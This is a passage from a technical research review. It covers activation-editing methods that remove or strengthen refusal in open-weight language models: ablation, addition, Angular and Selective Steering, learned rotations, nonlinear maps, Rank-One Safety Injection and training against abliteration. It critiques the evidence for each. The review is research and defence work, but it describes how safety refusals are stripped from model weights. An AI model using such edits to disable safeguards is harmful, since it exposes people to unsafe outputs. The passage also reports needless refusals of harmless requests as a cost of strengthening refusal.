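Dang and Ngo's results for addition are also hard to rely on. Addition broke Gemma 2 9B in their tests, but Vu and Nguyen tuned its strength and got a rate of 0.63 in the same model, the same as with rotation. HarmBench's classifier rarely mistakes repetition for harmful content, so most of the answers it counted as harmful were probably readable. Gemma can evidently tolerate addition, and Dang and Ngo either applied it too strongly or implemented it incorrectly. Much of Selective Steering's apparent gain in coherence over addition comes from models that broke in this way.

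Rotation has a practical advantage in tuning. Vu and Nguyen found addition harder and slower to tune because its strength has no upper limit and the right value varies from layer to layer. Rotation has a single angle, which only ranges from 0 to 360 degrees. A method that is easier to tune will often do better when researchers spend little time tuning the baselines, even if both methods can reach the same result.

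In Vu and Nguyen's table, HarmBench's classifier gives rotation and addition exactly the same totals in all six models, which also needs explaining. Their theory predicts similar results, because adding a multiple of the refusal direction turns an activation in the same plane that their rotation used in this test. But the results shouldn't be identical, since a fixed addition turns some activations more than others. Llama Guard 3 counted one more harmful answer for rotation than for addition in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and two more in the 7-billion-parameter one, so the answers can't all have been the same. Either the two methods' answers nearly all agreed, or one set of HarmBench scores is a copy of the other.

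The matching scores for addition and standard rotation in Dang and Ngo's main table already suggested a copying error, and their benchmark results make one more likely. The benchmark accuracies also match exactly in six models, but they differ in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama model answered 178 of the 400 questions correctly after addition and 114 after standard rotation. The two edits clearly had different effects, yet each of the three judges reportedly found the same number of harmful answers after both. Until someone reruns these experiments, the rows for addition and standard rotation should count as one comparison at most. The rows for ablation, adaptive rotation and Selective Steering don't have this problem.

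### Rotation can go past zero

Rotation and addition both produce more harmful answers than ablation. The toy activations from earlier suggest that this is because both can move an activation further than ablation does, and that turning has little to do with it. Ablation moves the harmful request h = (3, 4, 12) to (0, 4, 12), which is only halfway to the harmless one at k = (−3, 4, 12). Addition and rotation can both continue past zero in the first coordinate and reach k.

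Vu and Nguyen give this as one reason for preferring rotation. They argue that ablation fails when a negative component along a direction has its own meaning, and they found that harmful and harmless requests have components of opposite sign in their models. This difference in sign would explain why rotation tied with addition and beat ablation. It would also mean that moving activations to the harmless side matters more than preserving their length.

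A straightforward test would compare rotation with the affine correction of Marshall and colleagues, which moves the refusal coordinate to its usual value on harmless prompts without rotating the activation. Neither rotation paper includes this baseline. If it matched rotation, rotation's advantage would come from where the activation ends up, and a linear edit with an offset would be enough.

### Deleting a subspace or flipping it

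Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compared difference-in-means with another way of finding directions, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in five open-weight chat models. INLP trains a linear classifier to tell two sets of activations apart, removes the direction that the classifier used, and trains another classifier on what remains. Repeating this gives a series of directions, w₁ to wₖ, which together span a subspace. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, deleting the subspace gives

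h' = h − (h·w₁)w₁ − … − (h·wₖ)wₖ

This is nullspace projection, and with a single direction it is the same operation as ablation. Rocchetti and Ferrara also tested counterfactual flipping, which moves an activation to the other side instead of stopping at zero. The simplest flip subtracts each component twice:

h' = h − 2(h·w₁)w₁ − … − 2(h·wₖ)wₖ

If w₁ lies along the first axis and there are no other directions, deletion takes h to (0, 4, 12), while the flip takes it to (−3, 4, 12), which is k. Such a flip preserves length because changing a coordinate's sign doesn't change its square. Flipping two perpendicular directions at once is a half-turn in the plane they span. Counterfactual flipping is therefore closely related to rotation, although it comes from a different line of research.

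Rocchetti and Ferrara found the same pattern in real activations. Nullspace projection left the altered activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, while flipping moved them into the opposite cluster. Flipping suppressed refusal about as well as difference-in-means ablation, but nullspace projection was consistently weaker. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that a model may encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite.

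The two INLP edits act on the same kind of subspace, and flipping worked better than deletion, which supports the idea that pushing the component past zero helps. But ablating the difference-in-means direction only sets the component to zero, and it performed about as well as flipping. Removing the component can therefore be enough when the direction is good. This agrees with the 2024 results and makes the weak ablation baselines in the rotation papers look less representative.

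Deleting several INLP directions suppressed refusal less than deleting one difference-in-means direction. INLP finds directions that help a classifier distinguish the two kinds of request, but the model may not use all of that information to determine whether it refuses. *Centered Ablation* makes the same objection to methods that try to erase everything a classifier can detect. Deleting more information can change more of the activation without affecting the part that leads to refusal.

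Rocchetti and Ferrara also kept most of the suppression when they used only the leading INLP directions, with perplexity close to the unmodified model's. The strength of the edit can therefore be adjusted by changing the number of directions, which ordinary ablation doesn't allow. They call the comparison preliminary, and perplexity alone can miss repetition and lost abilities. The results show that a multi-dimensional edit can compete with ablation, but not that it does less damage.

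### Independent tests of Angular Steering

Dang and Ngo's paper comes closest to replicating Angular Steering on refusal, and it broadly confirms the adaptive version's compliance rates. It's less independent than a neutral test because Dang and Ngo were promoting a competing method. The same is true of other papers that use rotation as a baseline.

*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) applied Angular Steering to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The average gain was only 2.2 percentage points. The paper attributes this to the method's rotation of every activation to the same angle in the plane, regardless of the input. That may suit refusal, where the model either refuses or answers, better than sycophancy, which varies by degree. However, the test edited only one layer, while Vu and Nguyen edited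 activations throughout the model, so it may have used too weak a version of the method. The result provides little evidence for or against using rotations to remove refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues used Angular Steering as a baseline in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, and tried to match the methods by giving each the same nominal angle. The angle doesn't mean the same thing in each method. In their own method, it is the angle between the whole activation and the target direction. In Angular Steering, it is the angle of the part inside the steering plane. If p is that part and θ is the chosen angle, the edited activation's cosine similarity with the target direction is

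(|p| / |h|) cos θ

For the toy activation h, |p| is 5 and |h| is 13. At θ = 0, Angular Steering therefore reaches a similarity of only 0.38, while a method that controls the whole activation reaches 1. At the same angle, Angular Steering makes a weaker edit than such a method, except at 90 degrees, where both similarities are zero. Comparing the methods at equal angles can therefore make rotation look gentler or less effective because it changes the activation less.

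Later rotation methods, such as the one in *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026), face the same problem of finding a fair baseline. Whether ablation does as little damage as its reputation suggests also depends on the implementation. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of implementations of abliteration, a popular name for removing refusal by ablation. Their effects on school mathematics accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8. That range is several times as large as any difference between ablation and Selective Steering in Dang and Ngo's benchmark totals.

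## Do learned rotations and nonlinear maps show that one direction is not enough?

Two papers from 2026 train the edit instead of building it from a difference between averages. One trains a rotation in a larger subspace, and the other trains a nonlinear map. Each edit made models answer harmful requests about as often as a single-direction edit did, or more often. These results show that flexible edits can control refusal, but not that one direction is not enough, because training can produce compliance in ways largely unrelated to how the model normally refuses.

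### A rotation in a larger subspace

*Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* introduces StiefelSteer, which rotates activations inside a subspace found by training. If p is the part of the activation h inside that subspace and R is the learned rotation, the edit is

h' = (h − p) + Rp

In two dimensions, R is a rotation by a fixed angle in a plane. In more dimensions, R can combine several rotations, each in its own plane and by its own angle. A 20-dimensional subspace allows up to 10. The edit preserves length regardless of the number of dimensions.

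The researchers tested two versions of the learned rotation against three baselines on 200 harmful requests. The first baseline is Angular Steering. The second, Spherical Steering, rotates activations towards or away from one direction. The third adds a single direction found through training, using the method of Wollschläger and colleagues.

The table covers two of the three models tested. One is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger reasoning model. The other is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra safety training. Two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, determined which answers counted as unsafe. The science (ARC-Challenge) and math (GSM8K) scores are each based on 100 questions, and the perplexities are measured on Wikipedia text.

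| Model | Edit | Unsafe, Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe, Qwen3Guard | Science | Mathematics | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | None | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Angular Steering | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Spherical Steering | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Learned direction | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 29.1 |
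| DeepSeek 7B | Learned rotation, first version | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Learned rotation, second version | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 26.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Angular Steering | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 9.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Spherical Steering | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 9.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Learned direction | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 9.7 |
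| Qwen 1.5B | Learned rotation, first version | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 10.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Learned rotation, second version | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 9.6 |

On the DeepSeek model, the rotation scored only slightly higher than the learned direction. The difference between 0.90 and 0.84 is 12 requests out of 200, or only four or five when Qwen3Guard does the scoring. The rotation did better in mathematics, where the learned direction reduced the number of correct answers by 28. But the first version of the rotation increased that number by 13, which is unlikely to be a real improvement, so this test may be too noisy to measure smaller losses reliably.

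On the safety-trained Qwen model, the rotation raised the unsafe share from 0.00 to 0.89, while every baseline stayed at 0.00. Science accuracy hardly changed and perplexity rose only from 9.5 to 10.1, but the model lost 13 of its 64 correct mathematics answers. The second version damaged the text less and lost 8 correct mathematics answers, with an unsafe share of 0.78. These losses are modest for such a large change in behaviour.

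### Why every baseline scored zero

The Qwen result looks like the best evidence that one direction isn't enough, but the comparison has no baseline that deletes a vector, which is the operation behind the original single-direction claim. The learned-direction baseline adds a vector instead.

That omission matters because adding a direction can fail where deleting it works. In a separate study of Qwen 2.5 7B, described below, adding a learned direction scored 0.020 on StrongREJECT, the measure that requires useful answers. The researcher set the result aside as unreliable because Wollschläger and colleagues had found addition and deletion about equally effective. A near-zero score for this baseline can evidently result from how it was implemented.

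Spherical Steering may barely have changed the Qwen model, since the scores on science, mathematics and two other benchmarks match the unmodified model's to the last printed digit. The learned direction lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU from 0.557 to 0.460 but did not make the model comply. Its failure is therefore more informative than Spherical Steering's.

The extra safety training may also have made this model unusual. The model's name includes "EASE", which probably refers to the method for small models in *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). That method trains models to refuse plainly harmful requests at once and to reason only about disguised ones. Before any edit, the Qwen model refused all 200 harmful requests, but also 12 of 50 harmless ones, including a request for a short story about a lost robot. With that many harmless requests refused, the difference between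 the harmful and harmless averages is a poor guide to the difference between refusing and answering. This would weaken the two rotation baselines in particular, because both start from an estimated refusal direction.

In the other two models, the rotation seems to do more than remove refusal. Only 30 of the unmodified DeepSeek model's 200 answers contained a stock refusal phrase near the beginning, yet the rotation produced 76 more unsafe answers. Some refusals probably came later or used other words, since a reasoning model tends to deliberate first. That explanation is less plausible for the third model, Falcon3 7B, a base model with no safety training. It used a refusal phrase in 10 answers, but the rotation added 38 unsafe answers, raising the unsafe share from 0.73 to 0.92. The edit must have changed how the model continued many requests that it hadn't refused.

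Falcon's scores are also hard to interpret because much of the unmodified model's output did not answer the prompt. When asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, it produced an unrelated Java file, which a judge still labelled unsafe. Spherical Steering got a high unsafe share of 0.87 on Falcon, but science accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.64 and the model solved none of the mathematics problems. The learned rotation lowered Falcon's scores by four points in both science and mathematics.

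### Two dimensions, twenty or one

The researchers varied the number of dimensions used by the rotation on the DeepSeek model and averaged Llama Guard's scores, which run from 1 for safe to 4 for most unsafe. The unmodified model scored 2.62. With two dimensions, the two versions of the rotation had essentially no effect, scoring 2.58 and 2.65. The first version reached 3.67 at 20 dimensions and the second reached 3.64 at 35, and both stayed roughly level up to 300. The model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so both versions reached these scores using less than 1% of them.

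Angular Steering, one of the baselines, works in a two-dimensional plane. It raised the average score on the same model to 3.21 and the unsafe share from 0.52 to 0.72. Two dimensions can therefore have a substantial effect, which contradicts the conclusion that refusal in this model occupies 20 to 35 dimensions. The learned rotation may have failed in two dimensions only because training didn't find a good plane.

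The StiefelSteer paper treats Angular Steering as the two-dimensional case of its own method. If so, training failed to find an edit that the method could represent exactly. The match is inexact because the paper describes rotation by a fixed angle, while Vu and Nguyen rotate to a target angle. But Selective Steering does rotate by a fixed angle in a plane, and it worked in eight other models.

A plausible reason for the failure is that training has trouble finding the right position for a small subspace. A randomly placed plane in 3,584 dimensions contains, on average, about 0.06% of the squared length of any given direction, while a random 35-dimensional subspace contains about 1%. If training starts from a random position, the larger subspace therefore starts with much more overlap with the useful directions, even if the best edit needs only two dimensions.

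The dimension study also can't test one direction, because a rotation needs at least two. The learned direction, which uses only one, scored 3.55 on the same scale, nearly 90% of the way from the unmodified model's 2.62 to the rotation's best score of 3.67. The dimension study therefore measures how many dimensions this kind of rotation needed under this kind of training, which is different from the steering dimensionality that Wang and colleagues measured.

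The methods also differ in how much they can vary between layers. The learned rotation beat the learned direction only when it edited more than one layer. In a single layer, its two versions scored 3.29 and 3.08, against 3.54 for the direction. Editing more layers hardly helped the direction, and the researchers take this as a sign that the gain comes from the rotation itself. But the rotation has a separate subspace and separate turns at each layer, while the direction is the same throughout. A 35-dimensional rotation also has roughly 125,000 adjustable numbers per layer, compared with 3,584 in total for the direction. Testing a separate direction at each layer would show how much of the gain comes from the freedom to vary between layers.

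### A map that bends the space

*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) uses an invertible neural network instead of a rotation to give an activation new coordinates. The method sets one coordinate to its average for harmless requests, then runs the network backwards to recover an activation. This is close to the affine correction of Marshall and colleagues, except that the coordinates can be curved.

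Suppose refusal depended on an activation's distance from the origin of a plane, with harmful requests at distance 5 and harmless ones at distance 1. A curved coordinate could represent that distance. Setting it to 1 would move (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8) and (−3, 4) to (−0.6, 0.8). These two activations move in different directions, so shifting along one fixed direction could not produce both changes.

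Kim tested the nonlinear method on 313 harmful requests, and it scored 0.813 on StrongREJECT in Llama 3 8B and 0.760 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The linear baselines were the difference-in-means direction and the learned direction of Wollschläger and colleagues, which Kim both added and deleted. Kim plots the baselines' scores without giving the numbers and describes the nonlinear method's scores as comparable. On these two models, then, a single direction was about as good as the nonlinear map.

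The claimed advantage of the nonlinear method is precision. In Llama, it moved one activation per request by a distance of 3.5. Deleting the difference-in-means direction moved nearly 55,000 activations by a total of about 2,900, an average of only 0.05 each. Adding the direction moved 572 activations by about 3.2 each. The nonlinear method's total is therefore small because it changes only one activation. That change is about as large as each change made by adding the direction, and far larger than the average change made by deleting it.

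It is interesting that only one change was needed, but this doesn't show that the change left the model's other abilities intact. Azizi and colleagues' work on sharp directions suggests that a small movement can do disproportionate harm. Kim reports no benchmark accuracy or perplexity. High StrongREJECT scores make total collapse unlikely, but they don't measure how well the model handles ordinary tasks.

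Kim's best evidence for curvature comes from repeating the training with a linear map in place of the nonlinear network, which lowered the scores to 0.010 in Llama and 0.072 in Qwen. This control shows that nonlinearity mattered for an edit of one activation under this training method. It doesn't show that linear edits are inadequate in general, because the linear baselines did well on the same models. In another control, linear shifts at many later points in the network scored 0.689 in Llama and 0.415 in Qwen. At least in Llama, several simple edits achieved most of the nonlinear edit's effect.

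### Finding a route or making one

A flexible edit that succeeds in getting answers may not reveal how a model refuses, because it can create a way of getting them that the model would never use by itself.

Suppose a toy model has two coordinates and refuses whenever the first minus the second is greater than 1. Harmful requests sit at (3, 0) and harmless ones at (0, 0). A learned rotation might move (3, 0) to (0, 3), which changes the difference from 3 to −3 and makes the model answer. This edit uses two dimensions, and both affect the output. But setting the first coordinate to zero would have been enough to stop the refusal. Setting only the second to zero would change nothing, because it is already zero for both kinds of request.

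*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swap the value of a variable between two inputs, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, some invertible map will pass this test for any network and any algorithm, so passing it is uninformative when nonlinear maps are unrestricted.

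They also trained such maps on untrained language models with random weights. The task was to work out who receives an object in sentences about two people. The maps reached 100% accuracy under the swaps, even though the models couldn't do the task. The maps were reversible networks much like Kim's, and the accuracy was measured on examples held out of training. Good results on new requests therefore don't rule out a route that the map itself created. As models were trained, simpler maps gradually became sufficient, which suggests that success with a simple map is better evidence about the model.

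The proof doesn't apply directly to Kim's result. It shows only that a suitable map exists, not that training will find one, and Kim's network is small and strictly limited in how far it can bend the space. Kim also found that the method did little in early layers, worked best in middle layers and became less effective in later ones, and argues from this that the map isn't powerful enough to succeed regardless of layer. This is a reasonable reply to the most extreme version of the objection, but a created route also needs an activation that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and can still influence the answer. Both conditions are most likely to hold in the middle layers, so the pattern fits either explanation.

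Restricting edits to rotations makes it harder for them to link unrelated directions, but doesn't prevent it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that a linear map can connect a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. In one experiment, they used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether a language model continued with "is" or "are", although English verbs don't depend on gender. They also prove that pure rotations can create such links under stricter conditions, though the rotations they trained had weaker effects.

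In their second experiment, they found a two-dimensional subspace that let them control whether Llama 3.1 8B carried the one when adding two-digit numbers. They then deleted the subspace to test whether the model needed it, a check that the refusal papers lack. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random subspaces of the same size. This is strong evidence that the subspace, though sufficient for controlling the sum, is almost unnecessary for computing it. It isn't proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

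Researchers disagree about how much such cases matter. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that edits are misleading if they combine a direction the model ignores with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that genuine representations can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such a direction doesn't by itself make an edit misleading. The dispute matters a great deal for claims about how many directions the model itself uses, but it matters little for controlling refusal, since an edit that works by an artificial route removes refusal just as effectively.

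### Nearly perpendicular by default

The introduction to the StiefelSteer paper reports that the edited activations become nearly perpendicular both to the original activations and to those produced by refusal-based methods, and takes this to suggest that the safety-relevant structure "extends well beyond the refusal direction". The paper's later analysis and its conclusion withdraw this inference because unrelated directions in so many dimensions are close to perpendicular anyway.

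The withdrawal is right. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√3584, or about 0.017, so about 95% of random pairs are within 2 degrees of perpendicular. A learned edit at a large angle to the refusal direction may therefore reflect something new about refusal, or it may have nothing in particular to do with it.

This reasoning doesn't explain why an edited activation would be perpendicular to its own original, since the two start out identical. A rotation can only turn the part of the activation inside its subspace. For example, a rotation of the first two coordinates of (3, 4, 12) can at most reverse them, giving (-3, -4, 12), which is only about 45 degrees from the original. For one rotation to produce a right angle, at least half of the activation's squared length must lie inside the subspace. If the introduction's description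 is accurate, either the learned subspace contains much of what the activation represents or edits in earlier layers have added to the change, and neither would show that refusal needs many directions.

The two versions of the rotation also ended up on opposite sides of the unmodified activation along one axis of the researchers' plot, although both worked. If training can produce the same behaviour with such different rotations, neither one reliably shows how the model refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* supports similar caution about simpler edits, since adding any of its 11 distinct directions had much the same effect on refusal rates.

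### Experiments that could decide

Failed attempts to remove refusal by deleting a single direction are more direct evidence that one direction is not enough. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on a varied set of requests. Deleting a direction taken from the end of the prompt turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers. Deleting one taken from the end of the model's reasoning turned none. Deleting a third, averaged over the reasoning, removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. The paper concludes that no single direction removes refusal in this model. Tests of three estimated directions can't establish that, because a direction trained for the purpose might still work. The finding is still a serious exception to the 2024 result, and it suggests that refusal may be more distributed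 in models that reason before answering.

For StiefelSteer, the researchers say that the deciding control would constrain the rotation towards the refusal direction and measure what is lost. One way to do this is to take a learned edit that moves h to x and keep only the part of the movement along the refusal direction r:

h' = h + ((x − h)·r)r

If this reduced edit works as well as the full rotation, the extra dimensions were unnecessary. If it fails, one direction could still be enough, because part of a many-dimensional solution may not be the best one-dimensional solution. The full rotation would therefore also have to beat the best single-direction edits, including deletion and the affine correction. For a fair comparison, those edits would need a separate direction at each layer, as well as the conditions described earlier. If the rotation consistently did better across repeated training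 runs and new requests, that would show that one direction is not enough for equally good control.

To show that the model itself uses the extra dimensions, researchers would have to delete the learned subspace and see whether refusal falls while the text stays coherent, as in the addition experiment. They would also need to delete random subspaces of the same size for comparison, preferably ones that contain a similar share of the activation's length. If refusal falls only when the learned subspace is deleted, they should then delete everything in that subspace except the refusal direction. A further fall in refusal would mean that the other dimensions contribute.

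Tests of a nonlinear map need one more control, in which researchers train the same map to make refusal depend on something irrelevant, such as whether a request begins with a vowel. If that worked as well as Kim's edit, the edit's success would be stronger evidence of the map's flexibility than of the shape of refusal.

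## Can the same geometry make refusal stronger or harder to remove?

Most edits that weaken refusal can also strengthen it by moving activations in the opposite direction. Making refusal hard to remove is more difficult, because anyone with the weights can edit the model after the developer has finished it.

### Running a rotation backwards

*Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* presents StiefelSteer, a learned rotation. Because every rotation has an exact inverse, StiefelSteer can either remove or strengthen refusal using the same subspace.

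The reverse turn is guaranteed only to undo the first turn, but a defence applies it to activations that haven't been turned. In the earlier toy example, a 90-degree turn moves the harmful request (3, 4, 12) away from refusal, to (−4, 3, 12). The reverse turn moves the original harmful request to (4, −3, 12), which increases its refusal component from 3 to 4. But it also moves the harmless request (−3, 4, 12) to (4, 3, 12), so the model might now refuse that too.

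The paper describes the defence in two ways: in one passage the researchers train a rotation towards refusals, and in another they invert the rotation that removes them. If they trained the two rotations separately, the exact inverse contributed little to the results below. The shares of responses rated unsafe come from the same two judges as before, and the researchers also apply the baseline methods in the direction that should strengthen refusal.

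| Model | Edit | Unsafe, Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe, Qwen3Guard | Science | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | None | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Angular Steering | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Spherical Steering | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 4603 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Learned direction | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Learned rotation, first version | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 24.5 |
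| DeepSeek 7B | Learned rotation, second version | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 26.1 |
| Falcon3 7B | None | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 6.1 |
| Falcon3 7B | Angular Steering | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 6.2 |
| Falcon3 7B | Spherical Steering | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 8.4 |
| Falcon3 7B | Learned direction | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 6.1 |
| Falcon3 7B | Learned rotation, first version | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 6.4 |
| Falcon3 7B | Learned rotation, second version | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 6.1 |

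On the DeepSeek model, a single learned direction did almost as well as the rotation. Their unsafe shares, 0.02 and 0.00, differ by about four requests out of 200, although the direction raised perplexity by a third. The rotation had a much clearer advantage on Falcon, where no baseline brought the unsafe share below 0.62. Falcon is a base model without safety training, so it had little trained refusal to amplify. The rotation may have created a refusal mechanism there instead of strengthening an existing one.

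A model that refuses everything would also have an unsafe share of zero. The edited models' science scores are stable, so they still answer exam questions, but the main comparison doesn't include a rate of needless refusals. Without that rate, it is hard to judge how useful the defence would be.

### Writing refusal into the weights

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, propose Rank-One Safety Injection, which strengthens refusal permanently without further training. They find a difference-in-means direction s from 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions. They then change every weight matrix that adds to the residual stream, so that each update also moves the stream further along s. The change to each matrix is rank-one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row of numbers.

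The row they use is the average of the matrix's own rows. Multiplying that average row by an input gives the average entry of the matrix's output. If a block's original update is y, with average entry ȳ, the new update is therefore

y' = y + αȳs

where α sets the strength. Abu Shairah and colleagues describe this as a small, consistent push towards refusal. That is true only if ȳ usually has the same sign, because an update with the opposite sign moves the activation away from refusal. Nothing in the formula guarantees this, but the results suggest that the push usually went the right way in the models they tested.

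They tested nine safety-trained models on 550 harmful instructions and 512 harmless ones from Alpaca. They also tried disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection. The table gives percentages before and after the edit for five of the models.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Disguised requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 |
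| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 14.8 → 1.8 |

Refusal of harmful requests rose in all nine models, and MMLU scores changed by at most 0.6 points. TruthfulQA scores also rose in all nine, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 of their models. Together, these results are decent evidence that the direction affects how models answer TruthfulQA questions.

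Needless refusals increased most in the smallest models. Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that even in these models, refusals of harmful requests rose by more percentage points than refusals of harmless ones. But harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use. If 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful, the edit would make the smallest Qwen model refuse about 9 more harmful requests and about 713 more harmless ones. Alpaca instructions also rarely sound dangerous, so the rate of needless refusals could be higher for questions about, say, medicine or computer security.

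The edit also worked on four Dolphin models, which their developer had trained to ignore safety rules. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, refusal of harmful requests rose from 65.8% to 100%. These models refuse so little that the usual two sets of instructions don't give a useful direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues therefore added an instruction to refuse harmful requests when they recorded activations, and removed it for the tests. When they recorded activations without that instruction, the edit made three of the four models refuse less than before.

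A model that refuses plain requests can still comply with disguised ones. The Dolphin model that refused all 550 plain requests still complied with 82.3% of prompts from a set of role-play jailbreaks, down from 90.3%.

### The holder of the weights can undo it

Rank-One Safety Injection gives no protection against ablation of the same direction. The added push lies entirely along s, and ablation deletes everything along s, however large it is. If s is the first axis and the edit moves (3, 4, 12) to (5, 4, 12), ablation takes both to (0, 4, 12). Likewise, ablating s from the strengthened model's weights gives exactly the same weights as ablating it from the original's. Someone who had only the strengthened model would need to estimate s again, and might get a slightly different direction. The paper's main experiments don't test this or any other way of removing refusal.

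A rotation applied at run time is even easier to avoid, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the rotation. Strengthening refusal therefore helps companies that host a model, including an open-weight one, against users who can only send prompts. To protect a downloaded model, the developer would have to change how refusal works inside it.

### Refusals that start in different ways

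Chat models often begin their refusals with the same few words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that this repetition helps explain why one direction can control so much of refusal behavior. If every training example rewards the same first word, every example pushes activations in much the same direction. Training on more varied openings should spread these pushes across more directions.

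Labunets measures the spread with stable rank. Take the activation for each harmful request, subtract the average harmless activation, and write the results as the rows of a matrix M. Its stable rank is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁ is the largest of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much of M lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The top of the fraction equals the total squared length of the rows, and the bottom is the largest share of that total along any single direction. If the rows are (3, 0) and (3, 0), the stable rank is 18/18 = 1. If they are (3, 0) and (0, 3), it is 18/9 = 2. With rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) it is only 10/9, or about 1.1, although the rows still span two dimensions. Unlike a plain count of dimensions, stable rank gives little weight to directions that hardly matter.

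Labunets also applies stable rank to the opening words, representing each word by its own axis, and proves that it equals 1 divided by the frequency of the most common opening. It is 1 if every refusal starts with "I", 2 if the most common opening starts half of them, and 16 if 16 openings are equally common. The stable rank of the activations does not have to rise as far, because activations also depend on everything else the model computes. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Labunets found values of only about 1 to 3 across several sets of 60 requests.

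To test the idea, Labunets trained copies of this model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions that the original model answered, using between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals. Labunets tested each copy at the first point in training where it refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had higher stable ranks, and ablation reduced their refusals less. Labunets also grouped harmful requests by how the unmodified model began its refusals. Groups with more varied openings also had higher stable ranks, and ablation reduced their refusals somewhat less.

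Labunets tested each ablation on the same questions used to find its direction. This favours the person removing refusal, so a poorly fitted direction probably does not explain the resistance. The amount of training might explain it, because the copies needed different amounts to reach 60%, and Labunets found that the effect of ablation changed as training continued. The copies also learned to refuse a narrow subject, which may work differently from refusing harmful requests.

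Even if the mechanism is right, spreading refusal over two or three directions may stop an edit that deletes one direction but not an edit that deletes several. Labunets left the removal of several directions for later work and doubts that varied openings would be enough on their own. This defence would take little extra work, since a developer could vary the openings while writing the training examples.

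*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), by the same four researchers who proposed Rank-One Safety Injection, argues that ablation exploits short, uniform refusals. Its defense is to train models on longer refusals, along with 5,711 ordinary instructions to keep the models useful. Before ablation, the trained models refused every harmful test request. After ablation, their refusal scores out of 100 were 92.7 for Llama-2 7B, 90.9 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 96.7 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

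Ablation also damaged two of these models. Llama-2's MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8, and the smaller Qwen's fell from 59.6 to 54.4 while its perplexity rose from 26.7 to 49.5. This is good for a defender, because the attempt to remove refusal failed and also made the model worse. But the test used ablation based on the ordinary difference between averages. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, point out that nobody had tested any earlier defence against more than one kind of ablation. Their own comparison leaves out extended refusals, so it doesn't show whether this result would hold against other kinds of ablation.

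### Training against ablation

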